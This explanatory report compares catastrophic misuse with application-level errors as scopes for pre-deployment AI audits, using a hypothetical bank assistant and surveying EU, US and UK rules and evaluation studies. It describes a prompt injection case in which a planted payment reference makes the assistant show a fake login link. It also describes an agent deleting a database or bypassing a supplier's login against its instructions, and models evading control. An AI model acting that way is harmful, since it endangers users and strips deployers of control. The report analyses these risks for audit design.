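# Which risks pre-deployment audits of AI systems should cover: catastrophic misuse and application-level errors

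## What a pre-deployment audit is and the two kinds of risk it can examine

In a pre-deployment audit, someone other than the team that built an AI system examines it against stated criteria before the developer releases it or a customer puts it to a particular use. Outside examiners have long checked financial accounts, aircraft and food in this way. The practice is new for AI, and there is no settled list of what an auditor should look for. One leading candidate is catastrophic misuse, the deliberate use of an AI system to cause mass casualties or comparable damage, for example by making a pathogen with its help. The other is application-level errors, which are failures in the ordinary use of a product built on an AI model, such as a false answer, a biased decision, a data leak or a wrong action.

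A hypothetical bank wants an assistant on its website to answer customers' questions about fees, cards and payments. It rents a frontier model, meaning a general-purpose model at or near the best performance of its day, instead of training its own, and builds the assistant around it. If one auditor worked at the company that developed the model and another at the bank, they would ask mostly different questions.

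### Audits, evaluations, red-teaming and certificates

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit as a systematic process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's records, technology and claims, and reports whether the claims are accurate or whether the organisation meets applicable standards. An evaluation is narrower. It tests what a system can do or tends to do, and an audit uses the results as evidence. If the bank puts 500 questions about fees to its assistant and counts the wrong answers, it has run an evaluation. An auditor would also ask whether those questions resemble the ones customers send, what error rate the bank had promised, and whether the bank tested the version about to go live.

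*Safe for Whom?* (2025) divides most safety evaluations into those that measure capabilities (what a model can do) and those that measure propensities (how it tends to behave, for instance whether it flatters users or treats groups differently). A model may have a capability it rarely shows, so a reassuring result on one kind of evaluation does not guarantee a reassuring result on the other.

Red-teaming is testing in which people or programs act as adversaries to find failures. The term comes from military and computer-security exercises. According to *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025), its aim in AI is usually coverage, a view of all the ways a model or system could do harm. A red team that gets the assistant to reveal a stranger's balance has proved that the failure exists, but not how often customers will meet it, because red-teamers choose inputs that are likely to cause failures.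 For that reason alone, it makes sense to pair red-teaming with other forms of testing, as *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) recommends.

A certificate states that an organisation or product met a published standard. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) points out that AI developers already hold security certifications such as ISO and SOC 2. The bank's purchasing department will want to see these, but they concern how the developer protects its customers' data, not whether the assistant gets fees right.

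Several arrangements satisfy the requirement that the auditor be someone other than the builder. An internal audit department, the arrangement Gomez and colleagues study, works for the company it examines but reports directly to the board. *FLARE-AI* (2026) distinguishes such first-party evaluators from second parties, whom the company hires, and from independent third parties. Brundage and colleagues reserve the term "frontier AI auditing" for third parties with deep access to non-public information. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) uses "audit" more narrowly, for an examination of the technology. It prefers "assurance" for a wider, continuing effort at improvement that also covers processes, because "audit" often suggests a punitive inspection after something has gone wrong.

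### From the model to the application

The developer trains the model and adds safeguards, which are measures that stop a capable model from giving harmful help. These include training the model to refuse certain requests, screening inputs or outputs with classifiers, and monitoring accounts. The developer then sells access through a programming interface, which lets the customer's software send text to the model and receive an answer. The bank is the deployer, the organisation that uses the model in a product. It writes standing instructions that restrict the assistant to banking topics, connects the fee schedule and a tool that looks up accounts, and adds its own filter. The application is all of this together with the people who use it.

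So the same model can pass one examination and fail the other. Suppose the developer's auditor correctly finds that the model gives no useful help with pathogens, and the bank then connects last year's fee schedule. The assistant still gives wrong information to everyone who asks about overdrafts. Conversely, the assistant may answer flawlessly with the bank's instructions and filters in place, while the same model would help an intruder who reached it through another company's product.

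*Boiling the Frog* (2026), which presents a safety test for AI agents (systems in which a model takes actions through software tools, with limited human oversight), makes the general point that safety is a property of a model working in a particular environment through a particular harness, the software that feeds it information and carries out its actions. How testers access the model also matters. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) documents that benchmarks run only through the programming interface don't show whether the product people use answers as accurately or applies its safety mechanisms as consistently.

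Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, went further. She argued that nobody can assess the risk of a general-purpose model without an operational design domain, a term from automated driving for a description of the conditions under which a system should behave properly, and that such a model has too many possible applications to have one. The bank can easily write such a description (retail customers, two languages, the products now on sale, no investment advice), but the developer cannot. Auditors of catastrophic misuse avoid the problem by working backwards from a few outcomes, such as an engineered epidemic, instead of forwards from every use. This is workable, but the audit is only as good as its list of outcomes. The approach also matches a distinction that Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, take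 from European law, between risks that come from a system's purpose, such as ranking job applicants, and risks that come from the capabilities of the underlying model, which may be dangerous even before anyone deploys it.

The two audits still depend on each other. Brundage and colleagues hold that an audit of a downstream company is fully credible only if someone has also audited the underlying model. The bank's audit can also become outdated for reasons outside the bank's control, because the developer may update the model after the auditor has signed. Older engineering fields usually assume that a certified configuration stays frozen, and *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) identifies the failure of that assumption as a difficulty for any application that relies on another company's model. Brundage and colleagues think an audit's conclusions can become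 misleading within days or weeks.

### What each auditor would ask

An auditor of the model would start from harms that have nothing to do with banking:

- Could the model help someone with basic training in biology to make a pathogen, beyond what that person could manage with a search engine and textbooks?
- Could it break into a company's network, or guide a person who could not otherwise do so?
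- With the safeguards switched on, how much effort does it take to get this help anyway?

The comparison with a search engine shifts the question from dangerous information to uplift, which is how much better people do at a harmful task with the AI system than with the other means they have. The question about effort concerns jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to give help its safeguards should block. To answer all three questions, an auditor needs both the production version of the model and a version with minimal safeguards, because an auditor who sees only refusals learns little about what the model could do if those refusals failed. Brundage and colleagues include both versions in their list of useful access.

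An auditor of the assistant would have a different list:

- Does it state fees correctly, and as correctly on the tenth phrasing of a question as on the first?
- Can one customer get another customer's balance or address out of it?
- Do customers who write in imperfect English get worse answers, or more refusals?
- When the fee schedule does not cover a question, does it admit this or invent a figure?

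The tenth phrasing tests reliability, meaning how consistently a system does its task correctly over repeated and varied use. The leak has a hostile variant, prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an application reads, turning the application against its user or deployer. For example, a fraudster might send a customer one cent with a payment reference that instructs the assistant to display a link to a fake login page. When the customer asks for her recent payments, the assistant reads the reference too. The user is the victim in this case, whereas in a jailbreak the user is the attacker.

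The bank needed more than a general list of AI risks for this work. *Understanding and Mitigating Risks of Generative AI in Financial Services* (2025) reports a gap between general-purpose risk taxonomies and the risks of a financial application, and calls for assessing the whole system in its setting.

### Comparing the two risks

Five points separate the typical cases.

| | Catastrophic misuse | Application-level error |
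|---|---|---|
| Intent | A user means to do harm | Nobody means to do harm |
| Size of harm | Very large from a single success | Usually small in each case, sometimes grave, and large in total |
| Frequency | Rare | Routine in any product with many users |
| Who bears the harm | Mostly strangers to the product | Customers and people about whom the application decides; then the deployer, through complaints and claims |
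| Who can prevent it | The developer, and defenders outside AI such as laboratories and network operators | Mainly the deployer; the developer by making the model more reliable |

A sample of ordinary conversations gives a fair estimate of the assistant's error rate but almost no information about whether an attacker's best attempt would succeed. If the assistant confuses two credit cards, it will probably keep confusing them at about the same rate next week. But an attacker deliberately searches for a phrasing that works and may share it with others.

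Frequency has a similar effect. Suppose the assistant handles a million conversations a month and misstates a fee in one of every 500, or 2,000 a month. A random sample of 5,000 conversations would contain about ten of these errors. If the auditor finds no error in *n* randomly chosen conversations, she can be 95 per cent confident that the true rate *p* is below roughly 3/*n*, because (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> falls to 0.05 at about that value. So even if she finds no errors in 5,000 conversations, the bank could still be giving up to 600 wrong answers a month. Risk, in the engineering usage that Khlaaf defends, combines the probability of a hazard with its severity. An auditor can measure the probability of fee errors, but for catastrophic misuse she has few events to count and no random sample to draw. She has to infer that probability from the model's capabilities, the strength of its safeguards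 and a guess at how many people would try.

The two kinds of risk differ less consistently in size. Participants in a US National Science Foundation workshop agreed that the same action can be a minor inconvenience in one context and a catastrophic failure in another, according to the *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025). One of their examples is a fleet of automated vehicles that all make the same unsafe choice. A wrong figure from the bank's assistant costs someone a fee, but an equally wrong figure in software that balances a power grid could do as much damage as people usually associate with an attack.

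Researchers disagree most about who can prevent misuse. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, argue that the defences must sit mainly outside the model, because the model lacks the context to tell good uses from bad. The text of a phishing email is like that of any other email, and the malice is in the linked page, which the model never sees. *AI safety is sometimes a model property* (2024), a reply to their essay, accepts part of this but holds that some safety measures belong in the model and that blanket rules in either direction are unhelpful. The developer has one advantage over the bank in preventing misuse, because it can watch for suspicious accounts across all the services it hosts, while the bank sees only its own customers. The bank is better placed to prevent fee errors, since it can correct the schedule, narrow the assistant's topics or pass hard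 questions to a clerk.

### Cases that strain the distinction

Large-scale fraud is intentional misuse, but it resembles application-level error in almost every other way. For example, a criminal could use the bank's chosen model, through some other product, to write 10,000 messages in the bank's name. Each loss would be modest and would fall on an ordinary customer. Brundage and colleagues list fraud under intentional misuse, alongside biological weapons, so an auditor who covered that whole category would examine it. An auditor who looked only for catastrophic misuse would leave it out unless the total damage became enormous. The bank's own auditor would also miss it, because the fraud doesn't involve the bank's assistant.

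Sexual deepfakes, which are fabricated sexual images of real people, can severely harm a victim but pose no risk of mass casualties. The user makes them deliberately, and the victim usually has no connection with the product. Narayanan and Kapoor first cited such images as content that a model could identify as harmful in itself, then withdrew the example after a reader objected that a model cannot determine whether the person shown has consented. They still think it is worthwhile for a model to refuse all requests for nudes, because this blocks far fewer legitimate uses than refusing to write emails would. An auditor can examine this non-catastrophic misuse by testing whether the model itself refuses such requests.

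A chatbot that encourages self-harm endangers its user without any attacker being involved. The danger often arises after a long series of conversations that no single test question would reproduce. Brundage and colleagues class such cases as harms that emerge from the interaction between people and AI, separate from both misuse and unintended system behaviour. Under the definitions used here, they are application-level errors, because the product fails in ordinary use. Errors of this class can therefore lead to deaths, and "ordinary use" has to include use by people in distress.

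The actions of AI agents are harder to classify under this scheme. If the bank lets its assistant merge duplicate customer records and it merges the wrong two, that is an application-level error, because the mistake falls within its task. If the assistant deletes the whole database although its instructions forbid deletion, or bypasses a login to a supplier's system that nobody asked it to access, it has taken an unauthorised action, meaning one that neither its developer nor its user asked for or permitted.

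This is not misuse, because no person intended the harm. But the intrusion uses the same skills that the model's auditor looks for when she tests whether it can break into networks, and it can harm outsiders who never dealt with the bank. Her refusal tests would not catch it, because nobody makes a request that the model could refuse. The assistant's auditor, who checks whether it does its assigned work correctly, could easily miss it too, because an agent can complete its task perfectly and still cross a boundary along the way.

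*AI Safety* (2026) distinguishes failures in how a model interprets and pursues a goal from weaknesses in the permissions, infrastructure and oversight through which it acts. Either could explain how the model got past the supplier's login. The model may have treated the login as one more obstacle to its task, or the bank may have left a password where the model could find it. An auditor who examines only the model or only the bank's controls can find only one of these causes.

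The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, divides the risks differently. It classifies both unreliable performance and loss of control as malfunctions, separate from malicious use. Grouping them by cause is reasonable, since neither involves a malicious user, but an audit needs different tests to find out whether the assistant does what the bank asked and what else it does along the way.

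## What laws and official bodies ask audits to cover, and what published evaluations do cover

None of the AI laws described below would require the hypothetical bank to have an outsider examine its fee assistant before launch. In the European Union and California, the developer of the underlying model must assess whether the model could contribute to a catastrophe and give some account of the result, though it may do most of the assessment itself.

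### Duties aimed at catastrophic risk

The EU's AI Act (2024) puts special duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model poses such risk if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations (basic calculations used to measure computing effort). Systemic risk includes serious effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, if they stem from the model's most advanced capabilities and can spread through the products built on it. Discrimination by thousands of applications that share one model could arguably qualify. Developers must evaluate these models, including by adversarial testing, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has had the power to enforce them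 with fines since 2 August 2026.

A developer can show that it complies by following a voluntary Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. The Code is narrower than the Act's definition, because it names four risks that every signatory must assess:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- loss of human control over the model
- help with cyberattacks
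- harmful manipulation of people's beliefs or behaviour on a large scale

Signatories to the Code must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights, but they decide which of these need a full assessment. A signatory must therefore test for weapons risks but may decide that bias doesn't need the same treatment. Of the texts now in effect, the Code comes closest to requiring a pre-deployment audit of catastrophic misuse. Signatories must bring in independent external evaluators unless the new model is no riskier than one they have already assessed or they cannot find anyone qualified. Whether either exception applies can be disputed, and a developer that refuses to sign can try to satisfy the Act in some other way.

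California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026 and puts numbers on catastrophe. It covers foundation models (models trained on broad data for many uses) whose training took more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, ten times the EU's figure, and its heaviest duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A catastrophic risk under SB 53 is a foreseeable and material risk that such a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident in which the model does one of the following:

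- gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carries out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evades the control of its developer or user

A harm's size alone therefore does not bring it within the definition. Suppose a model that helps to balance a power grid miscalculates, and 60 hospital patients die in the blackout. The death toll is above the threshold, but the case matches none of the three routes, so the developer would not have had to assess it as a catastrophic risk. An attack on a hospital network in which a criminal gang steers a model step by step also seems to fall outside the definition, because people are supervising the attack. The second and third routes are closer to what the previous section called unauthorised action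 than to misuse.

Under SB 53, a large developer must publish a framework that explains how it assesses these risks, and a report with each new frontier model that summarises the results. It must also state how far third parties took part, but it does not have to hire any. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) explains that legislators risk entrenching bad policy if they act early and leaving people exposed if they wait. SB 53 therefore lets companies design their own risk management, requires them to disclose the evidence behind it, and gives government bodies the means to check their claims. On this view, it is premature to write a list of compulsory tests into law.

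Singer and colleagues note that New York and Illinois followed California's model. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The bill that legislators first passed set the threshold for "critical harm" at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, and later amendments brought the Act close to California's SB 53. The Act gives developers 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. It also creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services, but does not require an independent audit.

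Illinois's SB 315 requires annual audits from 2028. But frontier developers release models several times a year, so an auditor who signs off in January may have examined none of the models on sale in December. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within weeks, which is a risk with annual audits.

In the United States, federal review of AI systems before release is voluntary. President Trump signed an order on 2 June 2026 setting up a framework for prerelease review of "covered frontier models", according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026). The title refers to his revocation of President Biden's AI order in January 2025. Judging by the summary in EY's *Trump administration executive action alert* (2026), the new order is mainly about security. It calls for hardening government and private information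 systems against external threats and protecting American intellectual property from theft.

The United Kingdom has no frontier AI statute either. It relies on the AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models by agreement with their developers. When the government changed its name from the AI Safety Institute in February 2025, it said the institute would concentrate on chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, argued that a government's main job is to keep its citizens safe, and that the institute should protect them from people who would use AI against the country's institutions and way of life. He also said the change would help economic growth.

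The Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent British research body, objected that the government had removed bias from the scope of its own institute without saying who would take it over. Little in the announcement answers this objection. British equality and data-protection law still covers biased systems, but mostly through particular uses and complaints, after a product is in use. Kyle's argument supports giving priority to weapons and cyberattacks, but it doesn't justify having no public body test for bias before release.

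The institute's new remit is also wider than catastrophic misuse, since it includes fraud and sexual abuse. The British scope depends on whether the misuse is criminal, while SB 53's depends on how large the harm is and how it is caused. Two official testers could therefore both claim to cover "serious misuse" but examine different things.

### Duties aimed at applications

The AI Act's other main duties apply to high-risk systems, which it defines by use. The list includes hiring, education, credit scoring, some kinds of insurance, biometric identification, critical infrastructure, policing, migration and the courts, along with AI that serves as a safety component in regulated products such as medical devices and machinery. The bank's fee assistant is not on the list, but the same model would be covered if the bank used it to decide who gets a loan.

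The provider of a high-risk system must carry out a conformity assessment before putting it on the market. The assessment checks the system against requirements for risk management, data quality, documentation, record-keeping, information for deployers, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. This list covers the causes of application-level error fairly completely and resembles the questions the bank's auditor would ask. But the Act sets no error rate. It requires "appropriate" accuracy, which the provider measures and declares, and leaves the detail to technical standards. Legislators could agree on more than 50 deaths as a threshold for catastrophe, but no comparable figure exists for wrong answers, probably because loan decisions require a much lower error rate than film recommendations.

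For most uses on the list, the provider does this assessment itself. An outside body must examine biometric systems if the provider has not fully applied the official standards. AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, goes through whatever review the product already needs. So even when the high-risk rules apply in full, they will produce relatively few audits in the sense used here.

These duties do not yet apply. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force in July 2026, moved the duties for the listed uses from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028. For now, the EU enforces its rules on dangerous general-purpose models but not its rules on unreliable loan software. This gap comes from the delay, and nothing in the AI Act suggests that its drafters ranked the two risks in this order.

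California has gone further on companion chatbots, which are products that simulate a friend or partner. SB 1119, which Governor Newsom signed on 10 September 2026, protects minors who talk to these chatbots and requires operators to obtain independent child-safety audits. According to a WilmerHale post on Mondaq, a child who suffers actual harm from a violation, or a parent acting for the child, can sue the operator. None of the other California AI and privacy bills in that post gives individuals such a right.

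SB 1119 covers the self-harm case from the previous section, at least when the user is a minor. Like New York City's older requirement of bias audits for hiring software, it applies to one product and one group of likely victims. An auditor can work with a scope this narrow, but it leaves out every other application, and legislators tend to pick products whose harms have already been reported in the news.

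### Texts that could reach both risks

Two further California laws concern auditors. The California Legislature's *AB 1405* (2026) prohibits anyone from offering, selling or conducting a "covered AI audit" from 1 January 2029 without registering with the state. Registered auditors may not review their own work, negotiate for a job with the company during the audit, or assign anyone who held a responsible post at the company on the same subject in the past 12 months. The California Legislature's *SB 813* (2026) adds a voluntary credential. The state will designate auditors as independent verification organisations if they demonstrate expertise in assessing AI risks and choosing suitable methods. These organisations may accept market-rate fees from the companies they assess, as long as payment does not depend on the result.

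Both AB 1405 and SB 813 define a covered audit as an examination of the controls, processes or systems that a company has set up for its AI and needs in order to comply with state law. The definition doesn't specify any risks, so the scope of an audit depends on California's other laws, which cover catastrophe and children more fully than ordinary reliability. An auditor who checks compliance with SB 53 will look at controls against catastrophe, and one who checks compliance with SB 1119 will look at the protection of children. Where no state law sets a requirement, as with the accuracy of a bank's fee assistant, a covered audit may have nothing to examine.

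The first versions of SB 813 would have let private bodies certify both models and applications, and required those bodies to submit a plan for specific high-impact risks: cybersecurity, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, malign persuasion, and models that act autonomously or copy themselves out of the developer's control. A later draft defined a covered audit as a check that a system met minimum "safety, efficacy, reliability, or security requirements" in state law. Under that draft, an auditor would have examined how well the system works. The final wording instead calls for an examination of the company's controls, which can be orderly even if the product is poor.

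Amendments of 24 August 2026 also removed the planned standards. Under an earlier version, described in an analysis for the California Assembly, a state commission would have written minimum compliance standards and more demanding "advanced safety standards". The software trade group BSA welcomed the change in a letter, arguing that impact assessments and risk-management programmes can make AI development responsible without the problems that third-party audits create. BSA's members would have been among the companies audited, so its preference for internal tools is unsurprising, but only a comparison of results could show whether those tools are enough.

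Neither law obliges a developer or deployer to commission an audit. The incentive is supposed to come from protection in lawsuits, which legislators weakened in stages. The first version of SB 813 made a certificate a defence against liability, and the next made it grounds for presuming that the developer had taken reasonable care. The enacted version makes an audit "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a claim for harm. According to a law-firm note on Mondaq, the meaning of that phrase is unclear, and courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor. The bank might still want an audit of its assistant, since it is more likely to face a customer's claim than the developer is to face one over an epidemic. The incentive may therefore work better for application-level errors, if the definition of a covered audit includes them.

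The Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* gives 1 January as the date SB 813 takes effect. The state then has a year to write the criteria. According to the same note on Mondaq, Newsom's executive order of 18 September 2026 moved the deadline for publishing them up to May 2027 and the opening of the auditor registry up to the same year. The order also asked for recommendations, by 16 November 2026, on four stronger measures: on-site verification organisations at frontier developers, checks by those organisations of the companies' safety frameworks and risk assessments, a government-verified "kill switch", and reports of incidents in which developers lose control of a model. All four concern frontier developers. If California builds on its neutral audit laws in this direction, the laws will mainly address catastrophic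 risk.

The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is a voluntary agreement between President Trump and six firms: Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Each company promises to set up controls on its models, have an internal team and then an outside auditor or evaluator check those controls, and have a committee of independent board members oversee all of this. The accord is not legally enforceable, though the signatories accept that its measures could later become law, according to the Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. The same article reports that Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting without signing.

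The controls should cover the models' capabilities and alignment, meaning what they can do and whether they behave as intended. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the accord names cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, along with models that hack or access technical systems in unintended ways. This last risk is unauthorised action, which neither of the auditors in the previous section was sure to catch. The named risks do not include false answers, biased decisions or data leaks, although "alignment" could be read to cover a model that flatters or misleads its users.

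Business Standard also notes that the accord appoints no common auditor and prescribes no single testing method. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, regards this as its main weakness. The accord does not define who is qualified to assess a developer, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest, so two companies could keep the same promise with assessments of very different rigour. She also worries about narrow scope, because customers may read a favourable report on a few controls as approval of the whole system. Desai runs a firm that sells such assessments and would gain from stricter rules on who may perform them, but her point about scope still holds. AB 1405 partly addresses it by requiring auditors to list what they did not assess and where they lacked access or evidence.

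The table sets the texts side by side.

| Text | Risks covered | Who examines | When | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models, with Code of Practice | Systemic risks; the Code names weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks, manipulation | Developer; under the Code also external evaluators, with exceptions | Before release and afterwards | Applies since August 2025; Code voluntary |
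| California SB 53 | Over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, by three routes | Developer, which discloses any third-party role | Report with each new frontier model | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Close to SB 53 | Developer | Before release and afterwards | From January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Framework similar to SB 53 | Auditor | Every year | Audits from 2028 |
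| US order of June 2026 | Mainly security | Government | Before release | Voluntary |
| UK AI Security Institute | Weapons, cyberattacks, serious crime; no focus on bias | Government testers | By agreement with developers | Operating; no legal duty |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Safety and fundamental rights in listed uses | Mostly the provider itself | Before sale | Postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 |
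| California SB 1119 | Harm to children from companion chatbots | Independent auditor | Audits of operators | Signed September 2026 |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Whatever other state laws require | Registered or designated auditor | When a company commissions an audit | SB 813 from January 2027; registration compulsory from 2029 |
| White House accord | Cyber, biological and chemical threats, unintended access | Internal team and outside auditor | During training and deployment | Voluntary since September 2026 |

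### What developers publish about social impact

Developers may evaluate more than the law requires. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) offers the largest count of what developers report on the application side. Between July and October 2025, the researchers collected 186 reports that developers had issued with their models, such as technical reports, system cards (documents describing a model's tests and limits) and blog posts. They added 248 later sources, 211 of them entirely the work of third parties. They scored each report from 0 to 3 on seven dimensions: 0 for no mention of the subject, 1 for a vague remark, 2 for a result with little explanation of the method, and 3 for an evaluation described well enough for a reader to understand it properly.

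| Dimension | Release reports with no mention (of 186) | Average score of companies' release reports | Third-party results found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias and stereotypes | 67% | 0.76 | 465 |
| Sensitive content, such as hate speech | 50% | 0.97 | 1,388 |
| Unequal performance across groups | 65% | 0.70 | 386 |
| Environmental costs | 59% | 0.59 | 154 |
| Privacy and data protection | 83% | 0.30 | 162 |
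| Financial costs | 54% | 0.51 | 164 |
| Working conditions of data labellers and moderators | 92% | 0.13 | 0 |

The privacy figure matters most for a buyer like the bank. Five out of six release reports do not cover whether the model memorises or leaks personal information, so the bank has to test for this itself or rely on outsiders, who have published comparatively little on it.

Reuel and colleagues report an average score of 0.77 for developers' own reporting and 2.64 for third parties. Part of that difference comes from how they built the sample. They scored every release report on all seven dimensions, zeros included, but included a third-party paper only if it had passed peer review and evaluated at least one dimension. Leaving out the zeros gives a fairer comparison. By the study's own counts, release reports address a dimension in 429 of 1,302 possible cases, about a third, and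 the average score in those cases works out at about 1.7. Developers still give less detail than third parties, but much of the gap comes from dimensions they don't report on at all. The difference remains in a regression that controls for the year, the type of organisation and whether the model's weights were public, but none of these controls corrects for how the sources got into the sample.

The average score across all dimensions fell from 1.25 for models released in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.28 in the second quarter of 2025, then rose to 0.66 in the next quarter. Some of these averages rest on as few as four models and depend on which companies released models that quarter, so comparisons within one company are more convincing. Meta reported bias evaluations in detail for its early models, up to Llama 2, but mentioned them only vaguely for its most recent one, and the researchers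 saw similar declines at Google and Anthropic. Environmental reporting fell most clearly, from 2.25 to 0.18 over the same three years, and did not recover in the last quarter. The bias score rose from 0.32 to 1.09 in that quarter, so it is too early to say that developers have stopped reporting on bias.

Ten interviews in September 2025 with people who build or evaluate models help to explain the pattern. One interviewee from a company described bias as something "we downplay" in the current political climate. Another called the environment a touchy subject on which companies prefer to report nothing. Sensitive content gets attention because tests for it exist and because a chatbot that produces hate speech embarrasses its maker. Companies that want to report on privacy and labour conditions have few good methods for doing so. According to one interviewee, evaluations often run only if they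 "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". Ten people cannot represent the industry, and the interviewees came mostly from Europe and North America. But if the remark is roughly right, the wording of a law will largely determine which evaluations appear in system cards, and under a law that mentions only catastrophic risk, companies will evaluate other risks mainly when doing so helps their business.

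Reuel and colleagues looked at the evaluations that developers carry out with bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute and the frontier-model testers METR and Apollo Research, but left them out because they concern other subjects, such as biosecurity. The exclusion is reasonable for a study of social impact, and it suggests that the joint work with outsiders concentrates on dangerous capabilities. But without scores for those evaluations, there is nothing to compare 0.77 with, so the study can't show that developers test for catastrophic misuse and neglect everything else. Reports on biological risk might be just as thin.

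The study has other limits here. It records whether a developer reported an evaluation and in how much detail, but not whether the evaluation was sound. Companies may also run tests that they never publish. The seven dimensions do not include factual accuracy, which would be the bank's first concern, and three of them (environmental costs, financial costs and labour conditions) concern neither misuse nor application-level errors. The researchers deliberately considered models apart from any application, reasoning that testing an application requires setting-specific tests and knowledge that the developer often lacks. The bank therefore could not tell, even from a perfect score on all seven dimensions, whether its assistant quotes the right fee.

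### What researchers study

For *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) gathered 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, written at five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. They classed 1,178 of these as research on safety and reliability. When a paper had authors from several institutions, they credited each institution with its share, which left the equivalent of 1,527 corporate and 3,578 academic papers. They then searched titles and abstracts for words that indicate risks in deployed products. The percentages below are shares of each group's total output.

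| Area | Corporate papers | Academic papers |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, including hallucinations and coding errors | 24 (1.6%) | 28 (0.8%) |
| Medical settings | 9 (0.6%) | 53 (1.5%) |
| Finance | 9 (0.6%) | 36 (1.0%) |
| Misinformation, spam and phishing | 8 (0.5%) | 53 (1.5%) |
| Disclosure, audits and standards | 7 (0.5%) | 15 (0.4%) |
| Persuasion, flattery and addictive design | 6 (0.4%) | 16 (0.4%) |
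| Advertising, marketing and hiring | 5 (0.3%) | 16 (0.4%) |
| Copyright | 2 (0.1%) | 3 (0.1%) |

Together, these areas make up about 4 per cent of corporate and 6 per cent of academic work. Strauss and colleagues conclude that companies severely neglect the risks of deployment, and they blame commercial incentives and the belief that danger lies in the model itself. The counts support this conclusion for medicine and misinformation, where universities publish two to three times as large a share of their output as companies do. The conclusion doesn't hold for accuracy, to which companies devote twice as large a share of their papers as universities do, as one would expect of firms whose customers complain about wrong answers. Both groups publish very little on persuasion and flattery, in about equal shares.

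The absolute numbers are probably too low. A paper counts as medical only if its title or abstract contains a word such as "hospital" or "clinician", and as a paper on accuracy only if it uses terms such as "hallucinations" or "factual error". The searches could therefore miss work on "truthfulness" or "diagnosis". The search for misinformation also picks up phishing, which is deliberate misuse, so the table includes more than application-level errors.

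Most of the companies' influence is in two other fields, alignment (training models to behave as intended) and testing. Strauss and colleagues used AI models to sort the abstracts and estimated that only 15 to 35 per cent of the papers on testing deal substantively with systems in use. The share was about the same for companies and universities. Research before deployment can concern application-level errors as well as catastrophe. For example, a paper might measure how often a model invents citations.

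The researchers did not separately count papers on weapons or cyberattacks, and they excluded system cards, where developers publish many of their tests for dangerous capabilities. Like Reuel and colleagues, they measured only the application side. To find out which risk published evaluations cover more, someone would have to score the sections on weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control in one set of release reports on the same scale as the sections on accuracy, bias and privacy.

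## Theoretical arguments about which risks to audit

Counts of published work show which risks developers and researchers have focused on, but not which ones auditors should prioritize. People who want auditors to start with one risk or the other argue from the size of the harm, who suffers it and how much a test can reveal about it. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) distinguishes upstream safety, which considers a model apart from any application, from downstream safety, which assesses a system in its context of use. An audit of catastrophic misuse is mostly upstream work, and an audit of application-level errors is mostly downstream.

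### The case for putting catastrophic misuse first

Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023), in *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, made an early case for testing models for the worst harms. They defined "extreme" as on the order of tens of thousands of deaths, hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, or a comparable disruption of society, such as a war between states. These thresholds are far above the 50 deaths or $1 billion in California's SB 53. They observed that developers already tested models for bias, truthfulness and toxic language, but had very few tests for harm on this scale. Their rule of thumb is to treat a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be enough for extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that it pursues harmful goals of its own, so auditors don't have to estimate how many people would try to misuse it.

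The size of the harm matters partly because nobody can undo a catastrophe. If a bank's assistant quotes the wrong fees, the bank can count the complaints after launch, refund customers and correct the fee schedule. A developer can't wait until its model has helped someone engineer an epidemic and then fix the model, so it has to look for that danger before release.

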